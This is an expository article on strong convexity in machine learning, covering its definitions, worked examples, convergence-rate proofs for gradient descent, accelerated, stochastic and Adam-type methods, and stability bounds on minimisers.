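# Strong convexity as an assumption in machine learning: what it guarantees and whether neural networks satisfy it

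## What strong convexity means

A strongly convex function curves upward by at least a fixed amount at every point and in every direction, so its graph is a bowl with one lowest point and no flat stretches. In machine learning, the function is usually the loss, which measures how badly a model fits its training data. Training searches for model settings that make the loss small. Many theorems about how fast this search works, and how much its result depends on the data, assume that the loss is strongly convex. This assumption holds for some simple models but generally not for neural networks, so much of deep learning theory is a search for a weaker assumption that gives the same guarantees.

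### Loss, gradient and curvature

A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. A straight-line fit has two, a slope and an intercept; a large neural network has billions. Write them as one long vector θ, and write f(θ) for the loss. The gradient ∇f(θ) collects the partial derivatives of the loss, one for each parameter, and points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent, the basic training method, repeatedly takes a small step the other way:

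θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇f(θₜ)

Here η is the step size, which machine learning researchers call the learning rate.

Second derivatives measure how the slope changes. A loss with d parameters has d² of them, and the Hessian is the d × d matrix that contains them. This matrix is symmetric, so it has d real eigenvalues, which are the curvatures of the loss along d perpendicular directions. The curvature in any other direction is a weighted average of these. The loss bends upward along a direction if its eigenvalue is positive and downward if it is negative. If the eigenvalue is zero, the slope along that direction is not changing at that point.

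Gradient descent uses only the slope at the current point, and a small slope does not guarantee a low loss. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, give the example ε log(1 + eˣ), whose slope never exceeds ε although its value grows without limit. A guarantee about the final loss or parameters therefore needs an assumption that relates the slope to the distance from the minimum, and strong convexity is the classical one.

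### The definitions

A function is convex if the straight chord between any two points of its graph never dips below the graph. For a differentiable function this amounts to saying that the graph lies on or above each of its tangents:

f(y) ≥ f(x) + ⟨∇f(x), y − x⟩ for all x and y,

where the angle brackets stand for the inner product. Convexity rules out local minima that are not global. It still allows flat regions, and strong convexity removes those by adding a quadratic term with some μ > 0:

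f(y) ≥ f(x) + ⟨∇f(x), y − x⟩ + (μ/2)‖y − x‖² for all x and y.

Geometrically, for every point x, a round bowl of curvature μ fits underneath the graph and touches it at x. If the inequality holds for one μ, it also holds for every smaller positive μ. The strong convexity constant is the largest μ that works.

When the loss f has continuous second derivatives, it is μ-strongly convex exactly when every eigenvalue of its Hessian is at least μ at every point, a condition that is often easier to use. Garrigos and Gower (2024), in *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods*, derive this by subtracting a quadratic from f to get g(x) = f(x) − (μ/2)‖x‖². Expanding the squares in the convexity inequality for g gives the strong convexity inequality for f, so f is μ-strongly convex exactly when g is convex. A convex g is one whose Hessian has no negative eigenvalues, and the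 subtraction lowers every eigenvalue by μ, so g is convex exactly when the eigenvalues of f's Hessian are all at least μ.

A function does not need second derivatives to be strongly convex, as Davenport and Romberg (2026) point out in their lecture notes. For example, ½x² + |x| is strongly convex with μ = 1 even though it has a kink at zero.

Smoothness limits curvature from the other side. A function is L-smooth if its gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved:

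‖∇f(x) − ∇f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all x and y.

If a function is L-smooth, every eigenvalue of its Hessian lies between −L and L. If it is also μ-strongly convex, the eigenvalues lie between μ and L. The ratio κ = L/μ, called the condition number, is at least 1 and determines how many steps gradient descent needs.

Small examples show how these definitions come apart.

| Function | Hessian eigenvalues | μ | L | Minimisers |
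|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½(x² + 100y²) | 1 and 100 | 1 | 100 | the origin |
| ½x², as a function of x and y | 1 and 0 | 0 | 1 | every point with x = 0 |
| x⁴ | 12x² | 0 | no finite value on the whole line | x = 0 |

The loss ½(x² + 100y²) is strongly convex with condition number κ = 100. Its contour lines are ellipses ten times as long as they are wide, and over most of the plane the gradient points mainly along their short axis. At the point (1, 0.01) the gradient is (1, 1), so gradient descent starts about 45 degrees off the direct line to the minimum. The condition number also depends on the units of the parameters. If we measure y in units a tenth the size, so that z = 10y, the same loss becomes ½(x² + z²), with κ = 1.

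The trough-shaped loss ½x² is convex but has no curvature along y. The data don't constrain y, so two points a million units apart along y can both have zero loss.

The quartic x⁴ is strictly convex, meaning that its chords lie strictly above the graph between their endpoints, and it has a single minimiser, but it is not strongly convex. At x = 0, strong convexity would require y⁴ ≥ (μ/2)y², or μ ≤ 2y², for every nonzero y. No positive μ satisfies this, because 2y² can be arbitrarily close to zero. A function can therefore have a unique minimiser without being strongly convex. The quartic is so flat near zero that the loss at x = 0.1 is only 0.0001.

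### Rules for checking

Nobody computes the eigenvalues of a Hessian at every point of parameter space. Two or three rules usually settle the matter on paper.

The most useful rule is that a μ-strongly convex function plus a convex function is μ-strongly convex, which follows from adding the two defining inequalities. Its standard application is weight decay, which adds (λ/2)‖θ‖² to the loss. This term is λ-strongly convex, so it makes any convex loss strongly convex with a constant of at least λ. For example, a trough with curvatures 1 and 0 becomes a bowl with curvatures 1 + λ and λ. The rule requires the original loss to be convex. If the loss has a Hessian eigenvalue of −5 somewhere, weight decay with λ = 0.1 raises it only to −4.9, so the loss remains nonconvex.

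A weighted average of μ-strongly convex functions is also μ-strongly convex, and so is the maximum of two such functions. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) uses this kind of argument for a training loss that is a smoothed maximum over weighted averages of simpler losses. The proof shows that the averages are strongly convex, and then that the smoothed maximum is too, without computing a Hessian.

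Strong convexity also guarantees exactly one minimiser. At least one exists, because the quadratic lower bound forces the loss to grow without limit in every direction, and a continuous function that does so has a lowest point. Call it x*. The gradient there is zero, so the definition reduces to

f(y) ≥ f(x*) + (μ/2)‖y − x*‖²,

and every other point has a strictly higher loss. A merely convex function, as Bandeira and colleagues show, has no minimiser (eˣ, for example), or one, or infinitely many. Read backwards, the result is a quick test: two different minimisers are enough to prove that a loss is not strongly convex.

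### Predictions and parameters

Most of the confusion about strong convexity in deep learning comes from not specifying which variables the loss is strongly convex in. A training loss is computed in two stages. The parameters and an input determine a prediction ŷ, and then ŷ and the correct answer y determine the loss. The loss can be strongly convex in ŷ but not in the parameters, because the first stage may not preserve strong convexity.

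Squared error, ½(ŷ − y)², has a second derivative of 1 with respect to ŷ, so it is strongly convex in the prediction with constant 1, whatever model produced the prediction. Oliveira (2026), in *Kernel-based guarantees for nonlinear parametric models in Bayesian optimization*, observes that most common losses are strongly convex in the prediction, at least while the outputs stay in a bounded interval. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, shows why the bound matters. Its curvature as a function of the predicted probability p is at least 1. However, most networks output a score and convert it to a probability, and as a function of the score the curvature is p(1 − p), which approaches zero as p approaches 0 or 1.

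Now put a network in front of the squared error. *Rethinking Neural Network Learning Rates* (2026) uses about the smallest one possible: two weights M and w, one data point with input 1 and target 1, and prediction ŷ = Mw. With a small penalty on M the loss is (Mw − 1)² + 0.1M². At M = w = 0.1 its Hessian is

[ 0.22  −1.96 ]
[ −1.96  0.02 ]

with eigenvalues of roughly 2.08 and −1.84. The loss curves downward when both weights grow together, so it is not even convex, although it is strongly convex in ŷ and convex in each weight separately. If one always sets w to its best value for the current M (the example keeps both weights between 0.01 and 10), the loss that remains is a convex function of M plus 0.1M². By the sum rule that is strongly convex. The same fitting problem has the property or lacks it depending on the variables in which one writes it down.

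The chain rule explains where the negative curvature comes from. Banerjee, Cisneros-Velarde and colleagues (2022), in *Restricted Strong Convexity of Deep Learning Models with Smooth Activations*, write the Hessian of the training loss as an average, over the training examples, of

ℓ″ ∇ŷ ∇ŷᵀ + ℓ′ ∇²ŷ,

where ℓ′ and ℓ″ are the derivatives of the loss with respect to the prediction, and ∇ŷ and ∇²ŷ are the gradient and Hessian of the prediction with respect to the parameters. Strong convexity in the predictions makes ℓ″ positive, so the first term never contributes negative curvature. It can easily contribute none: each example supplies curvature along a single direction, and with more parameters than examples some directions get nothing.

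The second term can have either sign because it multiplies the current error by the curvature of the network itself. In the two-weight example, the prediction is 0.01 and the target is 1, so ℓ′ = 2(0.01 − 1) = −1.98. The second term puts this number in the off-diagonal entries, where it is much larger in magnitude than the 0.02 that the first term puts in every entry.

For a model that is linear in its parameters, ∇²ŷ is zero and the second term disappears, which makes linear models much easier to handle. Zheng, Wang and Yang (2026) make the same point about whole functions in *Global Convergence and Error Propagation in Neural Gradient Flows*. An objective that is strongly convex over a space of functions stays strongly convex when it is restricted to a linear subspace, as in classical numerical methods. But the functions that a fixed network architecture can represent do not form a linear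 subspace, since the sum of two of them may need a bigger network, so convexity over functions does not imply convexity over weights.

Strong convexity in the predictions is still useful, but it supports different conclusions from strong convexity in the parameters. One example comes from performative prediction, the study of models whose deployment changes the data they later receive, as when applicants adapt to a lending rule. Perdomo and colleagues proved in 2020 that repeated retraining converges if the loss is smooth and strongly convex in the parameters and the data do not react too sharply. In *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023) assume strong convexity only in the predictions, which allows the model to be a neural network.

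This has two drawbacks. The condition on how the data may react is more restrictive, and the theorem guarantees a stable model with unique *predictions*, where the older one guaranteed unique parameters. (If the set of functions the network can represent is not convex, the theorem guarantees only a small neighbourhood of a stable model.) The theorem also assumes that each round of retraining finds the exact minimum, which is the hard part for a network. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, three years later and in the same field, again assumes strong convexity in the parameters, so a reader has to check which kind of strong convexity each paper assumes.

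### Global, local and restricted versions

The definition above is global: the inequality must hold for every pair of points in parameter space. Theorists often settle for less.

Local strong convexity requires the inequality to hold only inside some region, typically a ball around a minimiser. The function 1 − cos x has infinitely many minimisers and bends downward between them, so it is not strongly convex globally. But its curvature is cos x, which is at least ½ when |x| ≤ π/3, so it is strongly convex on that interval with μ = ½. If the Hessian varies continuously and all its eigenvalues at a minimiser are positive, the function is strongly convex in some ball around that minimiser. The trough is not strongly convex around any of its minimisers, because each has a flat direction running through it.

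Anyone who assumes strong convexity only in some region must also prove that the relevant points lie inside it. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Networked Information Aggregation* (2026) assumes strong convexity only within distance 2 of the origin, then proves that the predictors it compares have coefficient vectors shorter than 1. In neural network training, the corresponding step is to show that gradient descent enters the strongly convex region and stays there, which is usually much harder than showing that the region exists.

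Restricted strong convexity requires the inequality to hold only in some directions, or more generally on a restricted set of points. For example, the trough is a parabola with μ = 1 along the x-axis. The idea comes from high-dimensional statistics, where there are more parameters than observations and flat directions are unavoidable. *A Unified Framework for High-Dimensional Analysis of M-Estimators with Decomposable Regularizers* (2010) makes it one of two conditions in a general theorem that covers sparse linear regression, among other methods. Roughly, the penalty term keeps the estimation error out of the flat directions, so the loss needs to curve only in the others.

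Banerjee and colleagues apply the idea to neural networks. They fix one of the two points in the inequality at the current parameters θₜ and let the other be any nearby point, except those in directions almost perpendicular to the average gradient of the network's outputs. The set of allowed points therefore changes with every training step. A condition like this can still be used to prove that the loss falls quickly, but not that the minimiser is unique, because two equally good sets of weights may differ in the directions it excludes.

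## Proofs about speed: why the number of steps grows with the logarithm of the accuracy

Gradient descent on a smooth, strongly convex loss shrinks the gap between the current loss and the lowest possible loss by at least a fixed fraction at every step. Each tenfold improvement in accuracy therefore takes a fixed number of extra steps. The proof is a few lines of algebra, and it assumes exact gradients. Training on large datasets uses noisy gradients, and the number of steps then usually grows faster than the logarithm of the accuracy.

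### The proof for exact gradients

Here θ* is the minimiser, f* is the lowest loss, and θ⁺ = θ − (1/L)∇f(θ) is the result of one gradient descent step with step size 1/L.

The first half of the proof shows that a steep slope guarantees a large drop. In an L-smooth loss, the gradient at distance s from θ differs from the gradient at θ by at most Ls. Adding up this difference along the straight line from θ to another point φ gives

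f(φ) ≤ f(θ) + ⟨∇f(θ), φ − θ⟩ + (L/2)‖φ − θ‖².

Now put φ = θ⁺. The inner product equals −(1/L)‖∇f(θ)‖² and the last term equals (1/2L)‖∇f(θ)‖², so

f(θ⁺) ≤ f(θ) − (1/2L)‖∇f(θ)‖².

The second half shows that the slope is steep whenever the excess loss is large. Strong convexity fits a round bowl underneath the loss at θ:

f(φ) ≥ f(θ) + ⟨∇f(θ), φ − θ⟩ + (μ/2)‖φ − θ‖² for all φ.

The bowl's lowest point is φ = θ − (1/μ)∇f(θ), where its value is f(θ) − (1/2μ)‖∇f(θ)‖². So f* is at least that value, and rearranging gives

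‖∇f(θ)‖² ≥ 2μ(f(θ) − f*).

Substituting this into the first result gives the guarantee for one step:

f(θ⁺) − f* ≤ (1 − μ/L)(f(θ) − f*).

After t steps the excess loss is at most (1 − 1/κ)ᵗ times its initial value. Since 1 − 1/κ is less than e^(−1/κ), the excess loss is below ε once

t ≥ κ log((f(θ₀) − f*)/ε),

where log is the natural logarithm.

The first half holds for any smooth loss, convex or not. The proof uses strong convexity only for the second half, the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality, which some nonconvex losses also satisfy. Garrigos and Gower prove that the parameters converge too, with the squared distance to θ* shrinking by the same factor, 1 − μ/L, at each step. *Lectures on Optimization* (Chewi, 2026) proves the slightly stronger result that two runs from different starting points approach each other at this rate.

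### The count on a small bowl

The bowl ½(x² + 100y²), with κ = 100, has the gradient (x, 100y), so a step of size 1/L = 0.01 changes the point as follows:

x → x − 0.01x = 0.99x
y → y − 0.01 · 100y = 0

At the starting point (1, 1), the loss is 50.5. The first step sets y to 0, and from then on the loss after t steps is ½ · 0.99²ᵗ.

| Steps t | x | y | Loss | Bound, 50.5 × 0.99ᵗ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
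| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50.5 | 50.5 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.490 | 50.0 |
| 100 | 0.366 | 0 | 0.0670 | 18.5 |
| 457 | 0.01012 | 0 | 0.0000512 | 0.511 |
| 458 | 0.01002 | 0 | 0.0000502 | 0.506 |
| 1,375 | 0.000001 | 0 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.0000503 |

A millionfold cut means a loss of 0.0000505 or less. Setting ½ · 0.99²ᵗ equal to this value gives 0.99²ᵗ = 0.000101, so t = 9.2004/(2 × 0.01005) = 457.7, and gradient descent reaches the target at step 458. The bound guarantees this cut once 0.99ᵗ ≤ 10⁻⁶, which gives t = 13.8155/0.01005 = 1,374.6, or 1,375 steps. The simpler formula κ log(10⁶) gives 1,382.

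The bound is three times the actual number of steps for two reasons. It has to cover starting points with y = 0, where the first step doesn't produce a large drop in the loss. It also guarantees only that each step multiplies the loss by 0.99 or less, while on this bowl each step multiplies x by 0.99 and the loss by 0.99² = 0.9801. Each further tenfold reduction in the loss actually takes about 115 more steps, compared with 229 by the bound, however small the loss already is, so both counts grow with the logarithm of the accuracy.

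A longer step works better here. Chewi leaves as an exercise the proof that 2/(μ + L) is the best constant step and shrinks the distance to the minimiser by a factor of (κ − 1)/(κ + 1) each time. On the bowl, the step is 2/101 and the factor is 99/101. The value of y now changes sign at every step instead of vanishing, but both coordinates shrink equally fast, and the millionfold cut takes 346 steps. The method fails for steps longer than 2/L = 0.02. With a step of 0.021, for example, y grows in size by 10% each time.

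### Losses that are only convex

Without strong convexity, the guarantee for gradient descent with step size 1/L is

f(θₜ) − f* ≤ L‖θ₀ − θ*‖²/(2t),

where θ* is any minimiser. Garrigos and Gower prove it by tracking the quantity t(f(θₜ) − f*) + (L/2)‖θₜ − θ*‖². Smoothness and convexity together imply that this sum never increases, so its first term can't exceed its starting value, (L/2)‖θ₀ − θ*‖².

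Under this bound, ten times the accuracy takes ten times as many steps. If we knew only that the bowl was convex, we would need about 1.98 million steps to guarantee the millionfold cut, compared with 1,375 under strong convexity.

Gradient descent is this slow, or nearly so, on some convex losses. On the quartic x⁴, starting from x = 1 with a step size of 1/12, it needs about 1,500 steps to cut the loss by a factor of a million and about 15,000 to cut it by a factor of 100 million. The loss falls like 1/t². Progress is slower on higher powers, which are flatter near the minimum. For xᵖ with p even and above 2, the loss falls like 1/t raised to the power p/(p − 2), which approaches 1/t as p grows.

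Chewi shows that adding a little weight decay doesn't restore the logarithmic step count for the original problem. Let R be the distance from the starting point to a minimiser. If the penalty is to change the answer by no more than about ε, its strength can be at most about ε/R². The penalised loss then has a condition number κ of up to 2LR²/ε, so the step count κ log(1/ε) returns to order 1/ε, multiplied by an extra logarithm. Weight decay therefore speeds up the solution only if one wants the minimiser of the penalised loss.

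### Acceleration and lower bounds

In 1983 Yurii Nesterov published a method that needs about √κ steps where gradient descent needs κ. It continues a little way along its previous move, and takes the gradient step from there:

φₜ = θₜ + ρ(θₜ − θₜ₋₁)
θₜ₊₁ = φₜ − (1/L)∇f(φₜ)

For strongly convex losses, the standard choice is ρ = (√κ − 1)/(√κ + 1), which is 9/11 on the bowl. The first step removes y as before, and after t steps x equals (1 + t/10) · 0.9ᵗ. Cutting the loss by a factor of a million now takes 63 steps instead of 458, and cutting it by another factor of ten takes 12 more.

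The square root follows from a restarting argument. For convex losses, Chewi proves that a version of the method in which ρ varies from step to step has excess loss of at most 2LR²/t² after t steps. After 4√κ steps, this bound is μR²/8. Strong convexity makes the excess loss at least μ/2 times the squared distance to the minimiser, so the distance has fallen from R to at most R/2. Restarting the method from there halves the distance again in another 4√κ steps. Reaching accuracy ε takes on the order of log(1/ε) halvings, so the total number of steps is of order √κ log(1/ε).

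The order of the two operations matters. Polyak's older heavy-ball method computes the gradient at θₜ, before the extrapolation. It matches this speed on quadratic losses, but Chewi notes that the same settings can make it diverge on other convex losses.

A lower bound on the number of steps limits how far any method could improve on √κ. It has to cover a whole class of losses, because a program that prints the minimiser of one particular loss takes no steps on that loss. It means that for every method in a given class, at least one of the losses takes at least the stated number of steps. Here the losses are all the L-smooth and μ-strongly convex ones. The methods are those in which each point is the starting point plus some combination of the gradients computed so far, which includes gradient descent and Nesterov's method.

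The hard loss is a chain in which each coordinate is tied to the next:

f(x) = ((L − μ)/8)(x₁² + (x₁ − x₂)² + (x₂ − x₃)² + … − 2x₁) + (μ/2)‖x‖²

Start at zero. The first gradient is nonzero only in coordinate 1, so the first step can change only that coordinate. The second gradient can also involve coordinate 2, and so on: after t steps, every coordinate beyond the t-th is still zero. At the minimiser the coordinates are q, q², q³ and so on, with q = (√κ − 1)/(√κ + 1). The coordinates that the method has not reached account for a fraction q²ᵗ of the initial squared distance, so

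f(xₜ) − f* ≥ (μ/2) q²ᵗ ‖x₀ − x*‖².

For κ = 100, no method in the class can cut the squared distance a millionfold on this loss in fewer than 35 steps. In general the number of steps must grow like √κ log(1/ε), so Nesterov's method is optimal up to a constant factor, but gradient descent with a constant step is not. Varying the step size brings plain gradient descent closer to this bound. Chewi cites a schedule, the silver step sizes, that replaces the factor of κ in its step count with about κ^0.786.

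The lower bound applies only when there are more parameters than steps. With few parameters, other methods can be faster. The conjugate gradient method belongs to the same class and minimises a strongly convex quadratic exactly in at most as many steps as there are parameters, so it takes two steps on the bowl. Newton's method is outside the class because it uses the Hessian. It minimises any such quadratic in one step, but that step requires solving a system of d linear equations.

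### Noisy gradients

The training loss is an average over n examples, and its exact gradient needs a pass through all of them. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) picks one example i at random and uses the gradient of its loss fᵢ instead:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇fᵢ(θₜ)

This is correct on average, but it contains noise that does not vanish when θ reaches the minimiser.

Suppose half the data are +1 and half are −1, and the loss on an example a is ½(θ − a)². The training loss is ½θ² + ½, so μ = L = 1 and the minimiser is 0. Gradient descent with an exact gradient and η = 1 reaches it in one step. SGD instead replaces θ by (1 − η)θ + ηa, which moves it towards +1 or −1 every time, even from 0. Its mean squared distance from 0 settles at a noise floor of η/(2 − η), which running longer does not lower. The floor is 0.053 for η = 0.1 and 0.005 for η = 0.01.

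Garrigos and Gower prove the general version. Assume that the training loss is μ-strongly convex and that each example's loss is convex and smooth, with smoothness constant at most L_max. For a constant step below 1/(2L_max), the mean squared distance to the minimiser is at most

(1 − ημ)ᵗ ‖θ₀ − θ*‖² + 2ησ²/μ,

where σ² is the variance of the single-example gradients at the minimiser. The first term shrinks as quickly as before. The second is the floor. To bring it below ε one must make η proportional to ε, and then the first term shrinks slowly. The total is about (4σ²/(μ²ε)) log(2‖θ₀ − θ*‖²/ε) steps, so the logarithm survives only as an extra factor on a count that already grows like 1/ε. Averaging the gradients of B examples divides the variance by B, which lowers the floor at B times the cost per step.

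The other option is to shrink the step size as training goes on. In the example with +1s and −1s, setting η = 1/t at step t makes θₜ exactly the average of the first t draws, so its mean squared distance from 0 is 1/t. For strongly convex losses in general, suitably decreasing step sizes give an expected excess loss of order G²/(μT) after T steps, where G is a bound on the size of the gradients. At this rate, cutting the excess loss by a factor of a million takes a million times as many steps.

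No better rule can avoid this when every step uses a fresh random sample. In the example, finding the minimiser means estimating a mean from T noisy draws, and the squared error of such an estimate cannot in general shrink faster than 1/T. Chewi adds that we should not expect acceleration to help either, since many of these stochastic rates are already optimal up to logarithmic factors.

Strong convexity still greatly reduces the number of steps needed. For losses that are only convex, the corresponding error after T steps is of order 1/√T, so reaching an error of 0.001 takes a million steps instead of a thousand, ignoring constants.

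The schedule requires a good estimate of μ. If we use 0.1/t instead of 1/t in the same example, the influence of the starting point fades like t^(−0.1), and nearly a quarter of the initial distance remains after a million steps. To fix this, Polyak and Ruppert proposed shrinking the step more slowly, like t^(−γ) with γ between ½ and 1, and reporting the average of all the iterates. Chewi proves that for strongly convex losses with bounded third derivatives, the error of this average after T steps is approximately Gaussian and of order 1/√T, with a spread that does not depend on γ.

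### When the logarithm returns

SGD with a constant step can still converge to the minimiser if the gradient noise is zero there. This happens under what Garrigos and Gower call interpolation, where a single parameter vector minimises the loss on every example. Every single-example gradient is then zero at θ*, so σ² = 0 and the noise floor disappears. SGD then needs about 2(L_max/μ) log(1/ε) steps, each using one example.

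Many over-parameterised networks fit their training data perfectly, but this interpolation is hard to combine with strong convexity. In linear regression with more parameters than examples, an exact fit almost always exists, but the loss has flat directions, so it isn't strongly convex. With at least as many examples as parameters, the loss can be strongly convex, but an exact fit needs noiseless labels. Weight decay restores strong convexity but generally moves the minimiser away from the exact fit, which brings back some of the noise in the stochastic gradients.

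Variance reduction needs no perfect fit, only a finite dataset that the method can revisit. The version that Chewi analyses, SVRG, occasionally computes the full gradient at a reference point θ̄. In between, it picks a random example i and moves along

∇fᵢ(θ) − ∇fᵢ(θ̄) + ∇f(θ̄).

The last two terms average to zero, so the direction is still correct on average. If θ and θ̄ are both close to the minimiser, the first two terms nearly cancel for every i and the last term is nearly zero, so the noise fades as training converges. With the +1s and −1s, the noise disappears immediately, because the expression equals (θ − a) − (θ̄ − a) + θ̄ = θ, the exact gradient, whichever example one draws.

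SVRG needs on the order of (n + κ) log(1/ε) single-example gradients, where κ is now defined using the smoothness of the individual losses. Gradient descent needs on the order of nκ log(1/ε), because each of its steps computes n of them.

### Adam

Neural networks are rarely trained with plain SGD. The most popular method is probably Adam, which Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba introduced in 2014. For each parameter it keeps a running average of the gradients and another of their squares. Two settings between 0 and 1, β₁ and β₂, determine how quickly these averages discount older gradients. Each step moves the parameter by the step size times the first average, divided by the sum of a small constant and the square root of the second average.

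Without noise, Adam can be as fast as the best momentum methods. *Sharp higher order convergence rates for the Adam optimizer* (Dereich, Jentzen and Riekert, 2025) proves that near a strict local minimiser, Adam's error can shrink by a factor of (√κ − 1)/(√κ + 1) per step, where κ is taken from the Hessian at the minimiser. RMSprop, which uses the average of squares but not the average of gradients, reaches only (κ − 1)/(κ + 1). For κ = 100, the factor is 0.82 for Adam and 0.98 for RMSprop. Adam's fast rate depends on its settings. *Optimal higher order convergence rates for the MUON optimizer* (2026) states it for β₁ equal to the square of (√κ − 1)/(√κ + 1). By that formula, the common default of 0.9 suits a κ of about 1,440.

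With noise, Adam usually converges to the wrong point. *Convergence rates for the Adam optimizer* (2024) shows that Adam approaches the zeros of a function called the Adam vector field, which are typically not zeros of the gradient. *Adam symmetry theorem* (Dereich, Do and colleagues, 2025) determines exactly when this happens for a simple class of problems, in which the loss on an example x is ‖θ − x‖² and the data take only two distinct values. SGD with suitably decreasing steps converges to the mean of the data, which is the minimiser. Adam does so if and only if the data are symmetrically distributed, which here means that the two values are equally likely.

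To see why, suppose that 90% of the data are 0 and 10% are 1, so the minimiser is 0.1. Near that point, a 1 produces a gradient nine times as large as a 0 does. SGD therefore takes a step nine times as large for a 1, which balances its rarity. Adam divides by an average of squared gradients that includes the current one, so it shrinks the rare large gradients more than the others. If both of Adam's averages included only the current gradient, Adam would use only the gradient's sign and would drift to the median, 0. With ordinary settings it stays much closer to 0.1, but the gap does not shrink to zero as training continues.

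The same work bounds the displacement for strongly convex problems in general, assuming that Adam's iterates stay bounded. The distance to the minimiser is at most the sum of two terms. The first is of order √η, where η is the current step size, and vanishes as the step size goes to zero. The second remains, and for batches of M examples it is of order (1 − β₂)/M once M is large enough and of order 1/M for smaller batches. The factor 1 − β₂ is 0.001 at the usual default of β₂ = 0.999 and fifty times larger at 0.95, a popular choice for large language models.

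The earlier analysis assumed that Adam's iterates stay bounded, which nobody had shown for strongly convex problems in general. *Uniform a priori bounds and error analysis for the Adam stochastic gradient* (Dereich, Do and Jentzen, 2026) proves this for a large class of them. Its bound on the size of the iterates holds for every possible sequence of data, not just on average, and stays finite as β₂ approaches 1, where an earlier bound for a simple quadratic problem grew without limit. Combined with the earlier analysis, it gives the first error bound for Adam on such problems without that assumption.

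The class contains only some strongly convex problems. Each example's loss must be strongly convex, not just the average loss. The difference between any two examples' gradients must also grow more slowly than the square root of ‖θ‖, the norm of the parameters. Quadratic problems with random targets meet both conditions. Ordinary linear regression does not, because when the inputs vary between examples, the difference between two gradients grows in proportion to ‖θ‖. Weight decay would make each example's loss strongly convex, but it would not slow this growth. A complete analysis of Adam is therefore still missing, even for strongly convex losses.

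### What the logarithm leaves out

The formula κ log(1/ε) draws attention to ε, but κ often matters more. Chewi's bound for gradient descent shows this well, because it covers convex and strongly convex losses in one expression:

f(θₜ) − f* ≤ μR² / (2((1 − 1/κ)^(−t) − 1))

While t is much smaller than κ, the right-hand side is almost exactly LR²/(2t), the bound for losses that are only convex. Strong convexity improves the guarantee substantially only after about κ steps. If κ is a million, that is about a million steps, and each further tenfold reduction in the bound takes another 2.3 million. A tiny μ can therefore make the bound useless in practice.

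The formula also counts steps without saying what a step costs. Take a dataset of a million examples and κ = 10,000, and ask for a millionfold cut in the excess loss. Leaving out constant factors, the theorems give these totals:

| Method | Order of growth | Single-example gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | nκ log(1/ε) | 140 billion |
| Nesterov's method | n√κ log(1/ε) | 1.4 billion |
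| SVRG | (n + κ) log(1/ε) | 14 million |

The total computation for SGD grows like 1/ε and depends on the noise in the gradients, but not on n. SGD therefore often needs the least computation to reach a rough answer and the most to reach a precise one.

These step counts are for minimising the training loss, whose minimiser is only an estimate of the best parameters for the population that the data came from. Chewi shows that when every example's loss is μ-strongly convex, the exact minimiser of the training loss has an expected excess loss on new data of order G²/(μn). Once the optimisation error is well below that, further steps barely reduce the loss on new data. A single pass of SGD, which uses each example once, already reaches the same order of excess loss with n single-example gradients.

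For a random sample of n = 10,000 values from the population of +1s and −1s, exactly minimising the training loss and running one pass of SGD with step sizes 1/t both give the sample average. Its expected excess loss on new data is 1/(2n) = 0.00005.

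## Proofs about stability: why nearly minimal loss means nearly optimal parameters

If a loss is strongly convex, any parameters with nearly minimal loss are close to its unique minimiser, and a small change to the loss moves that minimiser only slightly. Replacing one training example is a small change to the loss, so the trained model depends little on any single example. This limits how much worse the model can do on new data than on its training data. The proofs use two short inequalities, and they fail if the loss is flat in even one direction.

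### Distance from the minimiser

If θ is an ε-minimiser, meaning that its loss is within ε of the lowest loss f*, then (μ/2)‖θ − θ*‖² is at most ε too, by the quadratic lower bound from the first section. Rearranging gives the first bound:

‖θ − θ*‖ ≤ √(2ε/μ).

With ε = 0.0001, the distance to the minimiser is at most 0.014 for μ = 1 and 0.14 for μ = 0.01. Two training runs that both get within ε of the minimum loss end at most twice that far apart, wherever they started. On the bowl ½(x² + 100y²), where μ = 1, the ε-minimisers fill an ellipse that extends 0.014 from the origin along x and 0.0014 along y. The bound is therefore exact along x, the direction of least curvature, but ten times too large along y.

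To use this bound one has to know f*, and often nobody does. The gradient at θ is easier to get. Write down the strong convexity inequality twice, once from θ to θ* and once from θ* to θ, and add the two. The loss values cancel, leaving

⟨∇f(θ) − ∇f(θ*), θ − θ*⟩ ≥ μ‖θ − θ*‖².

Since ∇f(θ*) = 0 and an inner product is never larger than the product of the norms, a point with gradient norm g satisfies

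‖θ − θ*‖ ≤ g/μ.

If the gradient at θ has norm g, then θ is within g/μ of the minimiser. A gradient of norm 0.001 therefore puts θ within 0.001 of the minimiser when μ = 1, and within 0.1 when μ = 0.01. The excess loss is at most g²/(2μ), by the same inequality used in the proof about speed. *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (Daniely, 2026) includes this bound on the loss among the tools for a proof about residual networks trained one layer at a time. Using either bound requires a known lower bound on μ, such as the λ that weight decay guarantees for a convex loss.

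### Changing the objective

Suppose we add a term h(θ) to a strongly convex loss f, and the slope of h never exceeds G. At a minimiser θ′ of the sum the two gradients cancel, so ∇f(θ′) has norm at most G. The second bound then gives

‖θ′ − θ*‖ ≤ G/μ.

The added term does not have to be convex. If the sum has several minimisers, they all lie within G/μ of θ*. This bound cannot be improved in general, because adding −Gx to ½μx² moves the minimiser from 0 to exactly G/μ.

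Now let f be the average of the losses on n training examples, and replace example j by a new one. This adds (ℓ_new − ℓⱼ)/n to f. If each example's loss has slope at most G, the added term has slope at most 2G/n, so the minimiser moves by at most

2G/(μn).

For G = 1, μ = 0.01 and n = 10,000, that is 0.02.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues (2010), in *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence*, reach a similar result by comparing losses instead of gradients. Let D be the distance between the old and new minimisers. The new minimiser's loss on the old dataset exceeds the minimum by at most 2GD/n, because only two examples' losses contribute to the difference. Strong convexity makes this excess at least (μ/2)D², so D ≤ 4G/(μn). This is twice the bound obtained from gradients, but the argument needs no derivatives and also covers minimisers on the edge of a restricted domain.

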